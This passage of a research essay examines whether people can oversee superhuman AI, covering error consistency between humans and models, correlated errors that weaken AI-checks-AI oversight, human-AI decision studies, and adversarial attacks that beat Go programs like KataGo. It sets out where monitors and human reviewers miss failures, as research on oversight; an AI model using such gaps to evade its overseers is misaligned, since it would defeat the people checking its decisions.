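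But an imitation may not share the weakness the attacker needs to find. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked whether the original Maia has known human biases. Maia was more likely than the engine Leela to play captures and checks, as people tend to be, but no less likely to move pieces backwards. Since people are known to overlook good backward moves, an attacker trained only on Maia might miss that weakness. For a fair comparison, the imitation of a network should also be no more accurate than the imitation of a person.

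Some parts of the KataGo experiments can't be done with people. Researchers can't return a person to the state they were in before an attack. They could use a new volunteer for each game, but that would measure the weaknesses people share rather than one individual's. They also can't collect millions of answers from one person. Even a well-matched experiment would therefore compare people and networks only under fairly weak attacks. It couldn't show how a grandmaster would fare against an attacker with the access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo.

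## Do people and machines fail on the same cases?

People and machines fail on some of the same cases, but they usually share fewer errors than two people do. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from studies of image recognition. In Go and chess, researchers have compared when people and programs make mistakes during a game, but not whether they err in the same positions.

### Measuring the overlap

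Two decision-makers who are usually right will agree on most cases even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which discounts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected from unrelated errors is

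$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency compares this with the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person is right on 90% of cases and a machine on 95%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 85.5% of cases and both wrong on 0.5%, so the expected agreement is 86%. Now suppose that both are actually wrong on 4%. Then only the person is wrong on 6% and only the machine on 1%, so they agree on 93%, and

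$$\kappa = \frac{0.93-0.86}{1-0.86} = 0.5.$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means that the person and the machine share as many errors as chance would produce, and a $\kappa$ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases. A $\kappa$ of 0.5 can still mean a large overlap. The person in this example is wrong on four out of five of the cases that the machine gets wrong, and so could catch at most a fifth of its errors.

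$\kappa$ can be hard to interpret. In the example, it cannot exceed 0.64, because the person makes twice as many errors as the machine and they can't all be shared. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's $\kappa$ with people must also approach 0 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. A low value can therefore mean that a machine makes different errors from people or that it makes very few. $\kappa$ also counts two wrong answers as agreement, even if one viewer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck.

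### From 2020 to the newest models

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each of 1,280 images for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The average $\kappa$ between two people was 0.33, but between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, it was only 0.07. It was no higher between people and a second network, CORnet-S, although its designers modelled it on the brain's visual system. The $\kappa$ between the two networks was 0.71.

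*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low overlap in errors between people and networks to the large gap in their accuracy, rather than to different ways of seeing. That gap has since closed on many tests, and the overlap has grown. *LAION-C* (2025) reports overlap values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models trained on huge collections of web images.

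Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared them with ten people from an earlier experiment. The people were right 72% of the time and had an average $\kappa$ of 0.49 with one another. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) also matched people's errors as well as people matched each other's.

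The best score was 0.59, for Claude Opus 4.6. The two later versions of Opus scored only 0.33 and 0.39, although both were slightly more accurate. OpenAI's models scored between 0.43 and 0.47 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and just over 0.5 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. With only 80 images, some of these differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that models steadily become more like people as they improve. The people also saw each silhouette only briefly, while the models had no such limit, so some of the human errors may have come from the short viewing time.

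People still recognize distorted photographs better than many models do. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) drew geometric patterns over photographs and asked six people and five models to identify the objects. The people stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength, while most of the models did much worse, except for one that had trained on similar patterns. Across 36 models and several kinds of distortion, the attacks' success rate was only about three percentage points lower for models trained on ten times as much data, and about 13 points lower for models ten times as large.

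The difference between people and machines has shrunk since 2020 on some ordinary image tests, but unevenly. These tests also leave out the cases an opponent would choose, which matter most for adversarial blind spots.

### Images that divide the networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which classifiers confidently disagree. They used four adversarially trained image classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one classifier confidently labelled the image as, say, a lion and the other as a garbage truck. The
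search needed only the classifiers' outputs, not their weights. It produced 1,008 images, with three for each of 56 category combinations for each of the six pairs of classifiers.

Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with no time limit, and said how sure they were. Ten people judged each image. Each classifier gave the same answer as a person 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images built to make it disagree with another classifier, where guessing would give 50%. A person's answer matched the majority of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

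Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers compared on each image gave opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them, and the four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%. But one classifier could still have scored far above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who saw the images as one of the classifiers did, that classifier scored about 86% to 88%. The design therefore didn't guarantee the main finding, which is that none of the four matched people noticeably better than the others.

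The classifiers matched people more often, 65% to 72% of the time, on images built to make other classifiers disagree, which means much of each classifier's failure was peculiar to that network. Another 17 adversarially trained classifiers that had played no part in making the images matched people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people.

| Test and measure | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
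|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed shapes and textures, $\kappa$ (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.71 (ResNet-50 and CORnet-S) | 0.07 (ResNet-50) |
| Silhouettes, $\kappa$ (Athreya and Malladi) | 0.49 | not reported | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Images built to divide classifiers, share of identical answers (Reznik and colleagues) | 81.3% | 67.2% | 67.3% |

The last row is on a different scale from the others because its images have no correct answer, and it doesn't describe ordinary photographs. The researchers kept only images on which two of their classifiers disagreed. Other classifiers with similar training are likely to disagree on many of the same images, which would help explain why models matched each other no better than they matched people.

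As with the ring positions in Go, nobody searched for equivalent cases in people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have blind spots too. Their experiment also tested only image classifiers, so it doesn't show how a general-purpose model like GPT-5.5 would do on the same images.

An attacker can also distort images so that a network gives the original label more often than people do. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, distorted small photographs into coloured noise while making sure that one network kept giving the original label with nearly full confidence. A second network, not used in the attack, got only 49% of the most distorted images right, and five people in a pilot also did worse than the first network. The result is better evidence that people and the network differ than that the network sees better, because the attack was designed to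 preserve the network's answer, and it is hard to call a label correct when the image no longer shows anything recognisable.

### Do language models make one another's mistakes?

If human review is slow or expensive, a developer may use a second AI model to check the first. This works poorly if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The errors of more accurate models also tended to be more alike, so a more accurate checker may help less than its accuracy suggests.

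*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a study in which language models judged other models' answers, raises the worry that a model can't correct a wrong answer it would have given itself.

Newer tests also show models making the same mistakes as each other. On the questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

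In forecasting, language models appear to share errors more than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. It cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison is rough because those people answered different questions and some events surprise everyone, but the gap is large enough that three models probably provide much less independent evidence than three people.

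Asking the same model again helps even less. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow paths through images and report a sequence of eight colours. Repeated runs of GPT-5.4 on the same images agreed with a $\kappa$ of 0.78, and when two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence nearly half the time.

These results make a human reviewer look more useful by comparison, but they don't show that people would correctly answer the questions the models get wrong in common. A misleading option on a law exam may fool lawyers too. To find out, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions and calculate $\kappa$, as they have done with images.

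### Did professionals get better at Go?

The overlap can also change because human behaviour changes. Since 2017, Go professionals have been able to study with free programs stronger than any human player. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since then in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo.

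Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the number of percentage points by which its chance of winning fell short of that of KataGo's top move. If KataGo's top move gave a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–17. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

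Go programs probably caused most of the rise in the quality of human Go play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that play improved when free programs became available, not when AlphaGo first appeared. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises an earlier natural experiment in which Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have disrupted their practice in other ways too, but the timing of the improvement also suggests that the programs caused it.

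It is harder to say whether professionals now understand Go better. Shin and colleagues graded only the first 60 moves of each game, and the 2020 study found no clear improvement in moves 51 to 140. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player argues that professionals have merely memorised the patterns that programs play most often in the corners and sides. He thinks these patterns matter less than later decisions.

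Shin and colleagues had tested this explanation and found that scores also rose for moves that differed from KataGo's favourite, for replies to an opponent who had just differed from it, and for moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. The critic answers that Go players memorise local patterns rather than whole boards. In one of his own games, the position was new from move 7, but both players had memorised every move they made up to move 36 as part of a local pattern.

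This is a good answer to the tests that rely on new positions. A player can also know several good moves in a familiar corner, which would explain better scores for moves other than KataGo's favourite. But memorising better openings is still an improvement, though a narrow one. The lack of visible progress later in the game is weak evidence of stagnation. Once one player is far ahead, even a much better move hardly changes the estimated chance of winning, so a measure based on that estimate can miss real progress.

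Go openings may have changed less than players think. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that the burst of change after AlphaGo was brief and modest compared with earlier upheavals.

### How people and engines handle complexity

Two studies examine how complicated people and programs let chess positions become, which may help explain where each goes wrong. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) represented each position as a network that links pieces to the pieces they attack or defend and to the empty squares they contest. They measured a position's tension by the network's largest eigenvalue, which rises as more pieces depend on one another. When tension is high, a single mistake can upset much of the position.

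Across 1,200 grandmaster games and 1,200 games between top engines, tension peaked higher in the grandmasters' games, mostly because they followed openings they had memorised. Once the grandmasters had to think for themselves, they simplified the position sooner than the engines did. Human games with more thinking time had higher tension, which suggests that people simplify partly because they can't calculate everything in time.

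Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, adapted the measure to Go and applied it to professional games from 1980 to 2026. Professionals since 2016 have kept positions more complicated than their predecessors did, and their games are now close to those of the program Leela Zero in this respect. The researchers attribute the change to learning from AI. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before a program beat a top professional, so AI may not be the whole explanation. Higher tension is also not in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games have the most.

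The Go study also counted errors, defined as moves that lost at least three points by KataGo's estimate. In the part of each game where both sides still had a real chance, professionals erred on 4.4% of moves and programs on 2.1%. Over whole games, the programs appeared to make four times as many errors as professionals, but this is misleading because a program that is winning often gives up points to play safe, and one that is losing may play on in a hopeless position where a person would resign.

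The errors also came at different points in the game. Professionals made almost none in the first 40 moves, but erred on 5% to 10% of moves in the middle of the game and nearly 15% towards the end. The programs' error rate stayed low throughout. This suggests that people have particular trouble late in a close game, when many fights have built up or time is short. But the programs' games usually became one-sided early, so the figures for their later moves come from fewer games.

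People and programs also played different games, so these rates can't show whether they would fail in the same positions. Professionals and programs could both misplay the same fight even though professionals make more errors overall. To calculate error consistency, researchers would have to give both the same positions and judge their moves with a referee that doesn't share the programs' mistakes.

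### Could people inherit a program's mistakes?

A person who learns from a machine may become a better player but a worse check on the machine. Suppose a program is wrong on 5% of cases and a person on 10%, with unrelated errors, so that both are wrong on 0.5%. After studying with the program, the person is wrong on only 6% of cases, but both are now wrong on 4%, eight times as many as before, and $\kappa$ has risen from 0 to about 0.7.

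None of these Go and chess studies tested whether this happens. The Go scores couldn't have shown it, because Shin and colleagues used KataGo as the judge, and a professional who copied one of KataGo's mistakes would have received the full 100 points. The 2026 Go study has a similar limitation. Cerioli and colleagues note that certain groups of stones can mislead the engines used as referees. They checked KataGo's estimates of territory against Leela Zero's, but Leela Zero also misjudges rings, so the two engines could agree and both be wrong.

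People can learn from a machine without losing what they already know. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge that only machines have, knowledge that only people have, and knowledge that both share. Its researchers want to teach people what only machines know, whereas a person reviewing a machine's decisions relies on what only people know. A professional Go player could learn new openings from KataGo and still see at once that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger. Players are more likely to lose that ability if they stop judging positions for themselves, a temptation the critic of the Go study says he has to resist whenever he studies with a program.

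Researchers could test whether Go players learn mistakes from programs by looking at opening moves that early versions of KataGo recommended and later, stronger versions reject. If professionals took up those moves after 2017 and players without access to the programs did not, the professionals probably learned the mistakes from the programs. Researchers could also test how players judge ring positions. If people can pick up this blind spot from a program, players who trained mostly with KataGo before its developer began to repair the weakness should misjudge rings more often than equally strong players who did not.

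## When does a person improve a stronger machine's decisions?

A person improves a stronger machine's decisions when they correct more of its errors than they introduce by overruling it when it is right. On average, people in experiments have failed to do this, although they often make different errors from the machine. Those experiments used ordinary cases, with no opponent looking for inputs that make the machine fail.

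### Corrections and spoiled decisions

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the errors, which is impressive for someone weaker than the machine. But the reviewer also wrongly overrules 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 99 errors and brings the total to 159.

If the machine errs at a rate $e$, and the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and spoils a share $s$ of its correct decisions, accuracy changes by

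$$ec-(1-e)s.$$

The reviewer therefore helps only if $s$ is below $ce/(1-e)$, or about 0.4% in this example, which is one correct decision spoiled in every 250. The limit falls as the machine improves. If the machine made 10 errors instead of 100, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than one correct decision in 2,500 to help.

Low error consistency allows $c$ to be above zero, but it doesn't keep $s$ low, because someone still has to work out which is right when the person and the machine disagree.

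Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both sides of this sum. They put 3,957 questions to online workers in groups of three and to AI models. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. A Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the questions. The people's most common answer was right on 12.7% of the questions where Sonnet was wrong overall, and wrong on 15.5% where Sonnet was right, both as shares of the full set. Letting the people decide every time would therefore give

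$$65.3 + 12.7 - 15.5 = 62.5\%.$$

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the machine would score 78.0%. People can contribute a lot on these questions, but letting them make the final decision makes the results slightly worse.

### What 106 experiments found

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64. So doctors given an AI tool may improve and still get worse results than the tool would have produced without them.

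Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The type of task also mattered, with combinations losing 0.27 when the task was to choose between fixed options and gaining 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image, though the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero.

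One of the experiments shows the pattern clearly because it used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy it. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, and it would make stronger systems harder to supervise, because people who know less than the system would also be worse at judging when to overrule it.

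Individual results varied enormously, and chance explained very little of the variation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cautions that most of the experiments used simple classifiers from before today's language models. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports similar results from a 2024 trial with a language model, in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

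In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. Their results are therefore mostly about people choosing whether to override a machine, and other ways of combining judgements may do better.

### Too much trust and too little

People can give a machine's advice too much weight, which is called automation bias, or too little, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call automation neglect in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and the researchers judged the answers against the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the two would have beaten 86%, so the radiologists knew things that the AI didn't. Unlike the AI, they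 could sometimes read the patient's clinical history.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The AI's advice helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form,

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d\,\log(\text{own odds}).$$

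An ideal reasoner would have $b$ and $d$ both equal to 1. Automation bias means that $b$ is larger than $d$, and automation neglect means that $b$ is smaller than $d$. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so the radiologists heavily underweighted the AI.

Distrust alone can't explain the harm, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI, going by the same shadow, also gives 30%. If the AI has picked up nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30%. But the AI's 30% is three times the usual rate, so it looks like fresh evidence, and a radiologist who gave it full weight would go up to 62%. With $b$ at 0.26 and $d$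 at 1, distrust limits the error from counting the shadow twice, and the radiologist goes up only to 38%, which is still too high.

Distrust does more harm when the machine is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and spotting faked videos. When the AI correctly contradicted someone's first judgement, people switched only 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People mostly stuck with their first judgement, which is a good policy only for someone who is usually right when they and the AI disagree.

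Shi and colleagues found the opposite problem when some of their raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, before giving their own. These raters were about as accurate overall as raters without help (61.7% compared with 62.5%), but they correctly answered only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet had missed, compared with 36.7% for raters without help, and their mistakes were more like Sonnet's. In a task close to real oversight, they recognised 81.2% of unsafe plans by AI agents, compared with 89.7% for raters without help. Raters weren't randomly assigned to the groups, so some of these differences may have other causes.

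Perhaps people defend an opinion they have already formed, but start from the machine's answer if they see it first. Neither study tested this, but Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing them any advice.

### Averaging, overriding and routing

Three basic ways to use a person's second opinion are to average it with the machine's output, to let the person override the machine, and to send the person only selected cases, which engineers call routing.

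Averaging a person's estimate with a machine's avoids having to decide which is right. Suppose the machine's estimates are typically off by 1 and the person's by 2, with unrelated errors. A plain average is typically off by 1.12, which is worse than the machine alone. Giving the machine 80% of the weight and the person 20% reduces the error to 0.89, so even a much weaker judge can help if given the right weight. The benefit shrinks as their errors become more correlated, and in this example giving the person any weight no longer helps once the correlation reaches 0.5.

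Ranked lists of diagnoses can be combined, even though two diagnoses can't be averaged. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* for 2,133 written medical cases, using lists from physicians and five language models. A diagnosis scored 1 for first place on a list, a half for second, a third for third and so on, and lists from more accurate sources had more weight. Suppose the machine's list has a weight of 1 and a physician's 0.6. If the machine ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and the physician ranks the clot first and leaves pneumonia out, the clot wins by 1.1 to 1. If the physician had instead ranked first a diagnosis that wasn't on the machine's list, it would have scored only 0.6 and lost. So one physician can move a diagnosis that the machine already ranked high into first place, but can't do the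 same for one that the machine left out.

Adding a single physician improved the results of each model, and even of all five together. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different errors. When a model missed the right diagnosis altogether, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so a physician would probably add less to a current one.

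One person and one machine can't usefully vote on a yes-or-no decision, because whenever they disagree, the vote is tied and the better choice is to follow the stronger one. Berger and colleagues therefore tested a procedure that adds a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Neither person sees the AI's answer, so they overrule it only when both independently reach the other conclusion. If the errors of both people and the machine are unrelated, the two people's odds of being right multiply. Two people who are each right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1 apiece and 16 to 1 together, enough to improve on any machine that is right less than 94% of the time. To improve on a machine that is right 99% of the time, each would have to be right about 91% of the time.

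This procedure beat ordinary advice in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. It is less clear that it beat the AI alone. In about 21 cases out of 100, the AI was right and the first person wrong, and in about 13 the reverse was true. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the 21 and against it in 47% of the 13, which makes about 21 correct decisions across the 34 cases. People who received advice got about 17 or 18 right. Simply following the AI in all 34 would also have given 21, so on these averages the procedure only matched the AI.

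The results for the reviewer from the first example depend heavily on the procedure. In every row of the table, the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors they see and turns 1% of the correct decisions into errors. The last row covers the case where the machine marks 500 decisions as doubtful, including 60 of its 100 errors.

| Procedure | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
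|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One person may overrule any decision | 40 | 99 | 159 |
| Two people must independently agree to overrule | 16 | 1 | 85 |
| One person reviews only the 500 doubtful decisions | 24 | 4 | 80 |

The last two rows are optimistic, since two people often make the same mistake and doubtful cases are harder for people too. Still, someone who reviews only the doubtful cases could wrongly overturn about 5% of the correct decisions among them before making the overall results worse. That is over ten times the limit for someone who reviews every case.

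### Does the machine know when to ask?

Routing works only if there is a way to tell which of the machine's answers are likely to be wrong. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's own uncertainty was a good enough guide, because radiologists did better than the AI where its uncertainty was high and worse where it was low. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist who could see its predictions. If missing a diagnosis is harmful enough, radiologists would handle about half the cases of the lung condition that Agarwal and colleagues studied most closely.

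With language models, it has been harder to tell which questions to send to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants. On the test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the people's majority answer scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. Sending questions to people when the model was less confident raised the score to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions in 952, which could easily be luck. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

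Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the pairs scored on average 0.3 points lower than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time. That is well above chance, but too low to find most of the errors without also handing people many questions that the model had got right.

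Both studies used members of the public, and experts might do better, especially on technical questions. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which models scored below 70% in screening, so people had more to correct than they would in most uses of AI. Even so, a person was potentially a better partner for a model than a second model was. A perfect judge would have scored 78% to 79% when choosing between a model's answer and the people's, and 75% when choosing between the answers of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

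People sometimes improve a capable system's decisions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, with help from a standard planning algorithm and a language model. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the language model with the algorithm and people with the algorithm. This is possibly because an order is a quantity, so a person can adjust the machine's proposal slightly instead of having to accept or reject it. The result comes from only three simulated scenarios.

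### Human-computer teams in chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults an engine and then chooses the move. Engines of that time calculated short sequences very accurately but often misjudged long plans, so a person could improve on their choices. In 2005 two American amateurs running several engines won a tournament open to any mix of people and computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in handling the computers. The same year Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster who could consult other engines, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the strongest chess computer.

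Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd world championship, describes what a person used to contribute. In one opening, a published book and the engines of the day recommended castling, which kept White a pawn ahead but led to an endgame that Black could draw by blocking the dark squares. Edwards played a rook move instead, reached a different endgame and won. He could tell the two endgames apart, but the engines couldn't search far enough ahead to do so.

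Such chances have nearly disappeared since engines began to use neural networks. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win. Nine wins appeared in the following final in December 2023 after a player died, according to posts in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, so they were probably forfeits.

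Edwards thinks people can still sometimes improve on an engine's choices. In an article for *American Chess Magazine* (2023), he argues that when an engine rates several moves almost equally, a player should study earlier grandmaster games instead of automatically taking its first choice. He also thinks people may gain small advantages by manoeuvring for a long time behind fixed pawns. He tried this in the world final, where he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. He believed he could then force it one square further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. He chose another plan, and the game was drawn.

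The draws don't prove that people now add nothing. Both sides have a person and an engine, so any human contribution may cancel out, and if good play by both sides leads to a draw, there may be little left for anyone to add. A better test would pit teams of people and engines against the same engines running alone, with equal computing time and starting positions that one side can only just draw.

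## Can a person catch a superhuman system's blind spots?

A person can often catch a blind spot if something tells them where to look. An amateur consulted at the right moment can stop attacks that beat KataGo. But nobody can reliably find that moment, and an attacker can also target the person checking.

### What human-robust means

Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if, roughly, its worst performance is better than a person's average performance. In their exact definition, a hypothetical all-knowing observer watches the system and may at any point ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of its decisions. The system is not human-robust if the person, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than the system would alone. In Go, a substantially better outcome means winning a game the program would have lost.

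The phrase "person of ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it describes someone with the normal knowledge of a field who isn't a genius. Choosing a stronger person makes the standard harder to meet, so a program might be robust by an amateur's standard but not by a professional's.

An observer chooses the moment so that the only question is whether the person could make the decision. People can't reasonably choose the moment themselves. Without hindsight, they would have to predict where the program will fail or play better than it throughout, and nobody plays better than KataGo throughout. If they chose after seeing the disaster, they would know too much about how to prevent it.

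The improvement has to be consistent because anyone can guess right occasionally. It also has to be intentional, which Tseng and colleagues explain with a bad habit of some Go beginners, who rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves, but it may also remove stones that an attacker could have used later. Once the beginners learn that they don't need to capture dead stones right away, they stop doing so and lose the protection. A stricter standard could count such lucky habits in the person's favour. Nobody has measured how often the habit helps, but losing it could plausibly make a player both stronger and easier to exploit.

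The definition applies only to a stated environment, which in Go is a set of possible opponents. If it had to hold against every possible opponent, no program could meet it, because an extremely strong opponent could beat the program in every game but resign as soon as it detected a human move. Any person would then do better than the program against that opponent.

None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested is human-robust, even by the standard of amateurs. An amateur can stop most of the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring. Against the gift attack, the amateur only has to avoid offering the two stones, for example by connecting them. Against the fresh attacker that beat the hardened network, almost any move works except filling the ring's own last liberty. The estimate that amateurs would succeed virtually every time is based on how simple these defences are,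 and the team didn't test it on a group of amateurs.

The observer may also help more than the definition intends. A person who knows that the observer calls only when the program's move is bad can reject the move without looking at the board. A fair test would also include many calls when the program is right, and measure how often the person replaces a good move with a worse one.

### Who could call the person?

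Real overseers have no all-knowing observer, and KataGo's confidence is a poor substitute because it often stays above 99% until a move before the ring is captured. The overseers need some kind of alarm, but when mistakes are rare, most alarms will be false.

Suppose a program makes one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions. An alarm catches 90% of its mistakes but also goes off on 1% of its good decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the alarm will go off about 101 times, and on average fewer than one of those alarms will be for a real mistake. A person who checks them all will soon expect the program to be right.

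The same alarm is much more useful during an attack, because the attacker deliberately causes the rare mistake. If the program makes one fatal move in a game of 110 moves, the alarm will go off about twice on average, and nearly half of those alarms will be correct. So overseers might reasonably accept an alarm that is useless in ordinary play, if they can tell that an attack is likely.

### Two answers that can't both be right

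One possible alarm is a contradiction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for questions whose answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers themselves. If inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ satisfy some relation $P$, and the true answers must then satisfy a relation $Q$, the model's answers should satisfy it too:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\implies Q(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

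If they don't, at least one of the answers is wrong.

In a chess position without pawns or castling, for example, it makes no difference which way round the board is. Yet rotating or mirroring a position changed the estimates of Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, by as much as 69 percentage points in the examples that Fluri and colleagues show. Someone who has only just learned how the pieces move can see that both estimates can't be right. If the estimates are $a$ and $b$ and the true chance is $v$, then

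$$|a-b|\le|a-v|+|b-v|,$$

so one of them must be off by at least half the difference, or 34.5 points. The check doesn't reveal which one.

Forecasts can conflict in the same way. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since it can't win otherwise. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several rules of this kind. In 16% of cases, it strongly violated the rule that sporting records only improve and running totals never fall. It strongly violated a rule relating conditional probabilities in 59% of cases. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations they checked. Current models probably do better than GPT-4 on the simpler rules.

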